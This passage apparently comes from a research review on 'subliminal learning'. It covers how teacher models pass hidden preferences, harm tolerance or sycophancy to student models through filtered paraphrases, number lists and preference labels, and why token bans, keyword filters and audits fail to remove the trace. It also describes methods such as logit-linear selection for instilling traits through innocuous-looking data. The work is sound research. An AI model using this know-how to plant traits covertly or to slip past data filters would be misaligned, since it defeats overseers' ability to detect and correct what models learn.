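These results suggest that entropy would be a better guide to weak preferences than to strong ones, because weak preferences change the top word only at near-ties. The harm-accepting teacher's preference for "spread" seems fairly strong and may have overridden confident predictions. If so, a search limited to positions where the original model's entropy was high might miss some of the clearest evidence.

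## Experiments that fix the meaning or forbid the tokens

Two teachers that solve the same physics problem can include different steps, so their wording may differ partly because their content does. A paraphrasing task removes most of the variation in content, because the teacher must reword a given sentence. If a student still picks up the teacher's preference, the wording must have carried it. Researchers have also let a teacher write freely but banned the tokens that reveal its preference, to see whether the trace disappears or appears elsewhere.

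### Paraphrases of unrelated sentences

Gisler and colleagues began with 1,000 sentences that were not about animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. One teacher had a system prompt instructing it to love dolphins, for example, and to let that love influence its answers, while a neutral teacher had no system prompt. Both had to paraphrase each sentence faithfully, regardless of their views.

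An AI judge scored every paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. A filter removed paraphrases with words linked to the animal, which for eagles included "sharp", "powerful" and "vision". A second judge checked samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected about 2% of those the first had accepted. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases, roughly ten per sentence, and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. The table shows how often the answer was the teacher's animal.

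| Animal | Before training | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

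The neutral teacher's paraphrases alone raised the preference for eagles by 5 points, which the last column leaves out. The owl result could be due to chance. The share for wolves started much lower than those for dolphins and eagles, so its rise was small in points, but all three rose by about 60%. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different paraphrasing instruction, dog-loving and fly-loving teachers had no detectable effect.

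One weakness is that the neutral teacher had no system prompt, so its wording could differ from the other teachers' for reasons unrelated to any particular animal. The word "decide" may be an example. The eagle-loving teacher used it 29 times and its neutral counterpart once, but the dolphin-loving teacher also overused it, by 12 to 2. These counts are also weaker evidence than they look, because each sentence was paraphrased ten times, and consistently rewording three sentences could produce nearly all 29 uses. Measuring whether the eagle teacher's students also came to prefer dolphins would help separate a general effect from a specific one.

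Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences that disparaged their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The students' preference still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the rise. Teachers sometimes softened the insults, as when one turned "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters", but the second check found only seven such cases for dolphins and two for eagles, at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases it covered. People inspected only the paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, so subtler softening may remain.

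Another group independently found that paraphrases can pass on a preference, and Blank and colleagues reproduced this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A teacher model with a preference for tigers reworded Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. A keyword filter and then an AI judge removed anything that mentioned or alluded to tigers. The student model trained on the remaining text still came to prefer tigers, apparently through a single direction in its activations.

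In these studies, a teacher with a preference rewrote neutral text. Tang and Yen instead had neutral models rewrite solutions by teachers with a preference, and some of the preference survived there too. Rewording the questions doesn't reliably help either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) paraphrased mathematics problems but kept the biased teachers' solutions, and many of the students still acquired the preference.

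The paraphrase experiments are good evidence that wording can carry a preference when the meaning hardly varies. They don't show which words carry it, because Gisler and colleagues did not compare the teachers' probabilities position by position.

### Banning the most overused character

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, looked for the trace directly and tried to remove it piece by piece. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, a system prompt about one of 16 traits: a love of a rare animal, such as a raven or a slug, or an emotion, such as anger. The models then continued lists in six formats that contain no ordinary words, including three-digit numbers, punctuation marks, DNA-like strings and short lines of code.

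1. The teacher with the trait and a neutral teacher, whose prompt says only that it is a helpful assistant, continue the same lists. Each produces 12,288 answers in each of two separate batches.
2. Kim and Choi compare how often each character occurs at each place in an item, such as an 8 as the second digit. In the first batch, they look for the characters that the teacher with the trait overuses most.
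3. A difference counts only if it recurs in the second batch and exceeds a threshold based on how much neutral prompts differ from each other. For Qwen's numbers, the threshold is half a percentage point.
4. They ban that character at that place for both teachers, generate new answers and repeat the search until no difference passes.

For example, the slug teacher overused 8 as the second digit. After Kim and Choi banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. After a third ban, no new overused digit appeared.

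Across 192 combinations of two models, 16 traits and six formats, an overused character appeared at the start in 131, and a new one appeared after the first ban in 102. Neutral prompts produced no overused character in 24 runs of the same procedure. Qwen's chains of replacements for all eight emotions reached the 16-step limit in hexadecimal code, while most of Llama's chains ended after one to three steps. Kim and Choi named the effect after a balloon, which bulges in one place when squeezed in another.

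A simple calculation shows why banning tokens might remove one kind of trace but not another. Suppose a neutral teacher picks each of four digits with equal probability. One trait makes 8 much more likely, 7 slightly more likely and 1 less likely. Another trait raises only the probability of 8.

| Digit | Neutral | Several digits affected | Only 8 affected | Neutral, 8 banned | Several affected, 8 banned | Only 8 affected, 8 banned |
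|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.0% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 25.0% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Counting only the 8s would not distinguish the two traits. But the ban removes the narrow trait completely, while the excess of 7s under the broad trait grows from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

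This redistribution of probability explains only part of the new differences. In Qwen, it accounts for 56% of their size in number lists, but only 12 to 13% in DNA-like strings and hexadecimal code. A ban also changes what the teacher has already written, and each later choice depends on that text. When Kim and Choi kept the preceding text fixed and neutralised the places where the trait showed, its signal elsewhere stayed about the same size, so the trace doesn't automatically grow at one position to make up for a loss at another.

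Much of the trace is also not specific to the preference. All traits shared between 77% and 95% of the reproducible shift, and most of the first one to three links in Qwen's chains were tendencies every trait produced. Prompts to love, think about or hate something had similar effects on the model's internal state. An observer who noticed the first overused character would mostly learn that the prompt named some target.

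Kim and Choi therefore imposed the same bans on all eight of Qwen's rare-animal teachers. They compared each teacher's pattern of characters in one batch of output with all eight teachers' patterns in the other batch. The best match was the teacher's own pattern in 45 of 48 cases, compared with six expected by chance. On number lists, 17 of 32 combinations of teacher and ban produced an overused character specific to that animal, compared with two of eight teachers without a ban. In hexadecimal code, only one of 16 combinations did, so the evidence that bans bring out new traces of a particular trait comes mainly from number lists.

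In a harsher test, Kim and Choi banned a format's entire vocabulary. Qwen's snail teacher, unable to write digits, wrote "Snail, Snail, Snail". When they also banned "snail", it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". The ice teacher filled 94% of its list with words related to ice. However, the ban makes the task impossible, and any reader would notice output like this.

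### Why trained teachers behaved differently

Kim and Choi also installed traits by fine-tuning. A third of the training examples were short answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven." The rest were the original model's answers to prompts for lists and code. No character was overused enough to exceed the threshold in any of the 144 combinations they tested. The threshold was 2 to 16 times as high as for prompted teachers, because separately trained models differ from each other even without a trait.

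Kim and Choi argue that the higher threshold doesn't explain the result, because trained teachers with a trait differed from neutral ones no more than the neutral ones differed from each other. But that variation could hide a trace. Each prompted teacher's largest difference was at most four times its own threshold. In Qwen's number lists, the threshold for trained teachers was more than eight times the one for prompted teachers, so a trace as strong as any prompted teacher's would have fallen below it.

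Measurements inside the models provide better evidence that the two kinds of teacher differ. Fine-tuning mainly boosted the first token of the animal's name, such as "ch" for "chub", in almost any context. The boost barely shows in a list of digits, where "ch" doesn't belong. When Kim and Choi banned each format's entire vocabulary, the names appeared in 136 of 192 combinations for fine-tuned teachers and 104 for prompted ones. When they also banned the name, the chub teacher wrote "chum" and the quoll teacher wrote "quinoa" and "quell". Banning the first token as well left no measurable sign of the animal. This pattern resembles the narrow trait in the table.

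The training seems to have taught the teachers a word more than a preference. Teachers trained to like, dislike or merely mention an animal all became more likely to use its name, by about the same amount, whether the context was about liking or disliking. Tang and Yen also fine-tuned their teachers, but on decisions about risk, and the resulting differences involved many ordinary words. Whether banning tokens can remove a trace therefore probably depends on what the training taught, not just on whether the teacher was prompted or fine-tuned.

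### Large animals and large numbers

Part of the trace in number lists has a recognisable meaning. Kim and Choi compared 28 Qwen teachers, each prompted to love a different animal. For each teacher, they subtracted the share of new numbers below 300 from the share that were 700 or higher, then compared the result with the neutral teacher's. Positive values in the table mean that the teacher leaned toward large numbers.

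| Animal | Weight | Top speed | Lean toward large numbers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 190 kg | 80 km/h | +8.1 |
| Elephant | 6 t | 40 km/h | +5.5 |
| Crow | 500 g | 50 km/h | +2.5 |
| Whale | 50 t | 30 km/h | +2.3 |
| Ant | 1 mg | 0.3 km/h | −0.4 |
| Owl | 1.5 kg | 65 km/h | −2.4 |
| Tortoise | 100 kg | 0.3 km/h | −2.8 |
| Mouse | 20 g | 13 km/h | −3.2 |

Across all 28 animals, the lean had a correlation of 0.50 with the logarithm of the animal's weight and 0.49 with the logarithm of its speed. Weight and speed together explain 37% of the variation, and there are many exceptions, such as the owl and the ant. In one example, the teachers continued a list that began 760, 656, 734, using identical random draws. The lion teacher's next number was 822, the neutral teacher's was 642 and the turtle teacher's was 622.

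Kim and Choi tested whether the model's representation of size and speed causes the pattern by holding the matching directions in its activations at neutral values while it wrote. The spread between animals halved, and the correlation with speed fell from 0.57 to −0.20. The correlation with weight fell only from 0.52 to 0.38, so other features of the animals also matter. Holding two random directions fixed had almost no effect.

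How this meaning can appear in the text depends on which options the format allows. In lists of the size letters S, M, L and X, changing the prompt from "tiny" to "huge" raised the share of X by 4.0 percentage points and lowered the share of S by 3.9. In lists of B, D, K and P, the same change shifted no letter's share by more than half a point.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue instead that preferences reach the numbers through accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The preference passed on 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning. On their account, preferences for similar animals, such as lions and tigers, need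 not produce similar lists of numbers.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found more order than this account suggests. They gave teachers a preference for each of 30 colours, animals or cities in turn, and measured how a student's preferences for all 30 changed. Related traits transferred to each other more readily than unrelated ones in all 30 conditions tested. For example, number lists from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Colours that shifted the number frequencies in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with a correlation of 0.63, but the correlation was only 0.28 for trees.

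So accidental connections can't be the whole explanation, although they may still strengthen the effect. Hadley and Gultepe note that they tried only one version of the noise experiment and that it doesn't prove noise drives the effect in ordinary models. A trace may also contain meaning that has little effect on what a student learns.

### What students learned from the number lists

Kim and Choi tested this by training one copy of Qwen3-4B on the raven teacher's number lists and another on the snail teacher's. They measured how much more the first student favoured "raven" over "snail" than the second did, and called this difference transfer. In the main experiments it was very small, about 0.017 in log-odds, so the odds of "raven" over "snail" were less than 2% higher for the first student. The percentages below are shares of this effect.

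For one pair of animals, most of the transfer to the students came from a small share of the tokens. Training only on the 12% of tokens where the two teachers' probabilities diverged produced 1.17 times the usual transfer, and leaving those tokens out reduced it to 14% of the usual amount. Results for a second pair of animals varied too much to judge. In lists of mathematical operators, 87% of the transfer remained when the divergent tokens were excluded.

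Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three other models with three animals each in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* and also found the effect concentrated in a small share of the tokens. Divergence tokens made up about a tenth of their number lists and were the best guide overall to which tokens passed on the preference. Methods that estimate each token's influence from the student's training were less reliable. The best of them worked well for a preference for dogs in one Qwen model but much less well for elephants.

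Kim and Choi then changed the lists in several ways. The last column gives the average log-likelihood ratio per token between the raven and snail teachers, as a share of its original size. It measures how clearly the text still distinguishes the two teachers.

| Change to the lists | Transfer that remained | Evidence per token that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Same average first digit for both teachers | 104% | 98% |
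| Control: as much resampling, on an unrelated quantity | 83% | 99% |
| Four characters banned at their places | 64% | 86% |
| Fourteen characters banned at their places | 26% | 53% |

Kim and Choi equalised the first digit by changing how often each of the teacher's answers appeared in the training data, without editing the answers. This removed the raven teacher's lean toward larger numbers, the most obvious difference between the lists, and had no detectable effect on transfer. But it equalised only an average, and the two teachers still differed 83% as much as before in how often they used each first digit.

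The widest ban cut transfer by about three quarters, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount. A ban can therefore weaken what a student learns without removing the trace, so the balloon comparison doesn't fully hold. Across conditions, the log-likelihood ratio seems to track transfer better than visible frequencies do, but among datasets given the same treatment, a higher ratio did not go with more transfer.

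In another test, Kim and Choi dictated every number after the first three, so the teachers controlled only commas, spacing and when to stop. More than 90% of the two teachers' answers were then identical, character for character. The students still differed, but the raven teacher's students favoured snails. Even punctuation and length can evidently influence a student, though not necessarily toward the teacher's preference.

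### Patching the circuit that writes the trait

Kim and Choi also tried to block the trace inside the model. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Sixteen of them, which they call relay heads, pass much of the trait's influence on to the answer. While the teacher generated text, they replaced these heads' outputs with those of the neutral teacher's heads on the same text, a technique called patching.

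Banning digits stopped all four of the 16-step number chains tested. The share of the raven teacher's answers that contained "raven" fell from 9.2% to 1.3%. The ice teacher's share fell proportionally less, from 94.6% to 74.8%.

Patching also affected students that learned from the teacher's ordinary number lists, with no bans. Compared with patching 20 random heads, patching the relay heads reduced transfer by 46% (95% interval 20 to 72%). Also patching a few heads that carry the animal's identity brought the reduction to 52% (18 to 87%). Patching the random heads had no detectable effect. These results come from one pair of animals, one format and one model, and the intervals are wide enough that the reduction could be modest or large.

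About half of the transfer remained, so a trait can still reach a student after the visible chains stop. Patching the relay heads also left about 95% of the internal difference between two traits of the same kind. A chain ends once no single character is overused enough to pass the threshold, but many smaller differences can remain.

### Why a fixed list of positions fails

Records of which characters each teacher overuses may stop identifying its trait in text written after a ban. In Qwen, during the first three steps after a ban, a teacher's pattern resembled its own original pattern more than those of the seven other traits in its group in 54% of cases. From the seventh step on, this fell to 14%, about chance. The trait was still detectable from new text, since Kim and Choi matched it correctly in 625 of 632 cases when they compared two new batches written at the same step. Llama's original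 patterns stayed recognisable, though few of its chains ran long enough to test this well.

Predicting which character will be overused next is difficult even with access to the model. The allowed character that the trait boosted most was the next overused one in only 18 to 31% of cases. Which character is overused also depends on how likely each one was to begin with and on the text so far.

An observer could compare the models again whenever the available options change, but that requires a suitable comparison. Weckbecker and colleagues needed teachers with other preferences to find the divergence tokens. Egan and colleagues point out more broadly that existing methods of masking such tokens require knowledge of the trait. Madl tried to block a trait without knowing what it was, but the intervention ruined the student model before the trait weakened. The student's perplexity, the exponential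 of its average surprisal, had by then risen from about 26 to more than 40,000.

Yanagisawa and colleagues protected students without any list of positions by penalising them for departing from the original model, strongly at the start of training and less later on. Across five models trained on mathematics solutions, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 0.9 points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. The students still gained 22 points in accuracy, compared with 23 without the penalty. The method gives no information about where the preference was in the text.

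None of Kim and Choi's formats contains ordinary prose, so we can only infer that banning "spread" would move a trace to "travel" or another word. If the trace does move, a theory of how speakers choose among wordings would have to predict it from the alternatives still available in each text. A researcher could test such a theory by banning one wording at a time in paraphrases of the same sentence and checking whether the trace moves to the alternatives the theory ranks next.

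## Measurements inside models: why one preference shifts many choices

An instruction to love a particular animal changes which digits a model writes, although most digits have no obvious link to animals. The way a model converts its internal state into words offers an explanation. At each position the model holds a list of a few thousand numbers, its hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the state into logits. The matrix has one row u_i for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row and the hidden state h:

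z_i = u_i · h

If a preference adds a vector v to the state just before this step, the logit of each token i changes by u_i · v. The table gives invented changes for a vector representing a love of owls. For simplicity, it ignores the rescaling that most models apply before the output matrix.

| Token | Change in logit | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "owl" | +3.0 | 20 |
| "night" | +1.0 | 2.7 |
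| "spread" | +0.1 | 1.11 |
| "travel" | −0.1 | 0.90 |

The vector's main effect is to make "owl" twenty times more likely, but in a physics solution the word might start with a probability of one in a billion, so it would still almost never appear. If "spread" and "travel" were equally likely, though, the vector's minor side effect would shift the odds between them to 55 to 45, which is enough to change the word chosen in some solutions.

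Such side effects are hard to avoid because a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and only a few thousand numbers in its hidden state can't adjust every logit independently. A change that raises the logit for "owl" also shifts the logits of many other tokens. If the vector enters at an earlier layer, the later layers combine it with the context, and its effect on "spread" can differ from one sentence to the next. That would fit Tang and Yen's finding that "spread" diverged at only 38% of its occurrences, although near-ties could produce the same pattern.

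### One direction in the teacher and the student

Blank and colleagues tested whether a single vector of this kind explains subliminal learning, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Google's small Gemma-3-4B. They recorded the teacher's hidden state at the point where its answer begins, once with an instruction such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral one. The teacher vector is the average difference between these two states over many number prompts. The student vector is the average difference between the trained student's hidden state and the original model's, both with the neutral instruction.

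During training, the student's shift became steadily more aligned with the teacher vector. Students of a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Blank and colleagues then removed or added each vector to test whether it was necessary and sufficient.

| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector necessary? | Removed it while the instructed teacher wrote its lists | Students acquired almost none of the preference |
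| Teacher vector sufficient? | Added it to the original model, without the instruction, and trained students on the lists | Students acquired the preference |
| Student vector necessary? | Reset the student's state along this direction to the original model's value | More than half of the preference disappeared |
| Student vector sufficient? | Added it to the original model without any training | The preference rose significantly |

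The results were similar with computer code instead of numbers, and with a fine-tuned teacher. But the explanation is incomplete for the student. In Qwen, adding the student vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate the preference.

The vectors also helped to predict which preferences would transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to the original Qwen model and measured how often it named the animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how often a student trained on that animal's number lists named it. With only 16 animals, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.9. The model never named raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs when their vectors were added, and none of those preferences transferred. It often named peacocks when their vector was added, but that preference transferred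 only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no meaning. The students became better at predicting the steered text, and their internal states shifted in a matching direction, but they showed no recognisable new trait. An observer therefore can't conclude from a consistent shift in a model's wording that the model prefers anything.

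Hadley and Gultepe found a single direction only for some teachers. Students of teachers steered with an animal's vector shifted in the same direction at the same layer. Students of instructed teachers acquired comparable preferences, but their internal shift barely resembled the animal's vector. Training a single vector on the instructed teachers' lists, with the model's weights frozen, did not reliably pass on the preference either.

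The two groups derived their vectors differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats", which capture a topic, while Blank and colleagues used the instruction to love cats. This difference can't explain why training a new vector failed, since training could have found any direction. But the training allowed a change at only one layer, whereas Blank and colleagues added the student vector at every layer of Qwen. A preference may thus have one main direction even if adding a vector at a single layer can't reproduce it.

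### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation based on the output matrix. Because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, some unrelated tokens have similar rows in this matrix, and raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. They call such tokens entangled. On this account, a teacher that prefers owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to write "owl".

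Zur and colleagues found that the link also works in reverse. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 087, "owl" went from having a 1% probability to being one of the five most likely answers to a question about its favourite animal. An instruction to love the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists from the teacher with a preference for that animal than in lists from other teachers.

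An instruction passes through the whole network, though, so these prompts don't show that the output matrix creates the link. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still transferred to students trained only on tokens that were not entangled. When Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the students' preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so a substantial part of the effect didn't depend on rare tokens.

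### Weak leanings that add up

A student may not need any strongly linked tokens if thousands of texts each lean slightly in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measures this lean with a preference gap. For a text r written in reply to a prompt p, the gap is

G = log P(r | trait instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

where the average covers several neutral instructions. A single list can have a negative gap. Over the teacher's own output, however, the expected gap is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes what the teacher writes.

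In Qwen and Llama models, the gap of a single list only weakly predicted how far one training step on that list would move a student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's movement at 0.77 to 0.85. These correlations are higher partly because averaging within a group removes much of the random variation. Training on a large dataset averages out random variation in the same way. If each list leans toward the trait by a tenth of the typical random variation between lists, the total lean of 10,000 lists is ten times the typical random variation in their total.

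The theory in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* explains why a text that never mentions owls should lean at all. The log-probability of a text is approximately a dot product of two vectors, one that depends on the system instruction and one that depends on the prompt and the text:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

Changing the instruction s from neutral to owl-loving moves ψ in some direction, and every text becomes more or less probable depending on its own φ. The study of trait-direction drift supports the approximation. For each trait taken separately, three dimensions captured 73% to 90% of the variation left after subtracting each text's score under neutral instructions.

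This theory led to logit-linear selection, a method that instills a preference without a biased writer. It takes an ordinary set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better, and scores each pair by how much an instruction increases a model's preference for the better answer. Suppose the better and worse answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 with the owl instruction, and −41 and −41.5 without it. The instruction raises the margin from 0.5 to 2, so the pair scores 1.5. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the preference described in the instruction. The same method made models take on a persona or reply in a language that did not appear in the data, and the selected pairs worked on models with different architectures.

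### A judge that only chooses

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to number lists. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five continuations for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable each continuation was under the judge's instruction than under a neutral one, then marked the highest-scoring continuation as preferred and the lowest as rejected.

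They trained the neutral model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. They trained another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Both models then chose a favourite from five animals. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's animal, measured from the probabilities of the five options.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Difference between the two |
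|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The last column is the cleanest comparison because both students saw the same texts. The control student learned from pairs chosen by a different rule, which favoured the continuation that was most probable under the neutral instruction. When students imitated the preferred or rejected lists instead, the difference was much smaller for cats (1.2) and lions (2.3), and about the same for pandas.

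Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per comparison, since a label only records which of two texts is better. But picking the best and worst of five texts is a choice among 20 ordered pairs, which can convey up to 4.3 bits. They also tried a more realistic judge, which saw two continuations and named the one it preferred. One student was trained on the judge's labels and another on swapped labels. With an instructed judge, the first student favoured the judge's animal more than the second did in 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Chance would be 50%, so any effect of the labels was in the wrong direction. A judge that had already learned to love the animal from number lists did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

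Even so, in the main experiment, an observer would have to look for the preference across the collection of lists rather than at individual token positions. A neutral model wrote every token, so the preference did not cause any of the word choices. It affected only which lists the researchers kept and how they labelled them.

### Different traits depend on different parts of the network

Madl argues that no single mechanism explains every case. He looks for a trait's carrier, the part of the network that can be removed or replaced to stop the trait from transferring, while the student keeps what it was openly trained to do. The table summarises three kinds of trait.

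| Trait | Carrier | Must the models share starting weights? | Best check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits, in a small image network | Internal layers | Yes | Compare the student's first training step with the teacher's change in weights |
| Favouring a particular name | Output matrix | No | Scan the trained student for unusually probable tokens |
| Agreeing with false statements | Mainly internal layers | Partly | None of the four audits worked |

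In the digit experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights learns only to copy these extra outputs on random noise inputs, and afterwards it recognises digits well above chance. In this setting, the direction of the student's first training step predicted how much it would learn, with a correlation of about 0.95.

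Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out why copying the extra outputs helps. The digit outputs and the extra outputs use the same internal layers, so training one set also changes the other. In a simplified case with one training step, the student's digit logits change in proportion to MMᵀg, where g is the direction that would improve the teacher's digit recognition and M describes how strongly the two sets of outputs are linked through the shared layers. The change never points away from g, because

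g · MMᵀg = |Mᵀg|² ≥ 0

The number of extra outputs also limits the rank of M, so a network with few extra outputs can pass on only a few features. The signal therefore involves all the shared layers but has few dimensions.

Li and colleagues also explain why "high-entropy inputs" such as random noise teach the student better than real images. "High-entropy" here describes how varied the input images are, not how uncertain a model is about its next token, so this result isn't evidence for watching high-entropy positions in text.

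Madl's results support token entanglement in the case of a favoured name. He excluded the name of a commercial organisation from everything the student learned to predict, but the student's probability for the name in new text still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level. This happened because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens whose rows in the output matrix were similar to the name's. Removing the overlap between the name's row and the rows of those tokens nearly eliminated the rise, while random changes of the same size did not.

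The tendency to agree with users' false statements transferred differently. Madl excluded words that signal agreement or correction, but students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. The transfer depended mainly on the internal layers, and no particular token became suspiciously probable. The training data still included the situations that trigger the behaviour, so this result is narrower than transfer through unrelated text. A tolerance of harm, such as the one Tang and Yen studied, is also a way of responding to situations, so it might be more like this tendency than like a favourite name, though nobody has tested what carries it.

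### Whether transfer requires low-rank training

Most of these students were trained with LoRA, which keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and adds a trained correction BA, so the student uses W + BA. The correction is the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction adjusts 8,000.

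Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of preferences rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves were strongest at rank 64. Full fine-tuning transferred none of them. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student.

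Low rank makes transfer easier but isn't required, since full training also worked once the student had enough different lists. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student and students at every rank tested acquired a strong preference. For the higher ranks, showing 25,800 different lists twice worked better than repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times.

Feng and colleagues also weakened Blank and colleagues' claim that students need an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent, which doesn't do this, worked with 100,000 different lists but not with 10,000 lists repeated 30 times.

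A possible explanation is that limits on training favour simple solutions. A student can memorise a small set of lists, but this gets harder as the number of different lists grows. Adopting the teacher's preference changes the predictions for all the lists at once. Consistent with this, penalising large weight changes led a rank-256 student to acquire the preference about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student, or more strongly. However, full training on large datasets did not seem to produce a low-rank change, so the student's solution need not be as simple as a single direction.

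Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these experiments show what is possible more than what is typical. Results for the same model can also differ widely between studies. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. In the study of trait-direction drift, Llama 3.1 students named owls 18% of the time on average but barely acquired preferences for four other animals. Hadley and Gultepe reported rates close to 100% for several animals in the same model.

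The fully trained student and the rank-1 student learned from the same 25,800 lists, so the difference between 3% and 87% came entirely from how they were trained. A student's failure to learn the teacher's preference is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no trace of it. The result also depends on how researchers test the student. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

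### Few dimensions, many positions

A preference represented by one direction inside a model can still affect many positions in its text, since the same vector may be present at every step of writing. Its visible effects could still be concentrated in a few tokens, as they seem to have been in the number lists that Weckbecker and colleagues studied. The weak leanings that accumulate over thousands of lists may not change the model's top choice of token at any position. Someone who checks only divergence tokens or open positions would probably find only part of the trace, and how large a part depends on the trait and on how the model acquired it.

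A student's preference can also take effect far from the words that taught it. Nief and colleagues switched their students' LoRA corrections on and off at individual tokens. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere else had little effect. An analysis of only the open positions in such a student's answers would therefore miss where the preference enters.

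When the trace consists of numbers, it also seems to be largely specific to one model. The study of trait-direction drift compared three models as teachers and students. For each pairing, the student first selected the quarter of the teacher's lists that most favoured owls according to the student's own probabilities. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the student preferred owls after training.

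| Source of the lists | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama teacher | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma teacher | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

In five of the six pairings of different models, the chosen lists had a higher average preference gap than in the same-model comparison, but the students learned less. A high score from a different model is therefore not a reliable sign that a text will pass on a preference. Blank and colleagues found a similar mismatch between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding OLMo's trait vectors made it worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen wrote under the same traits.

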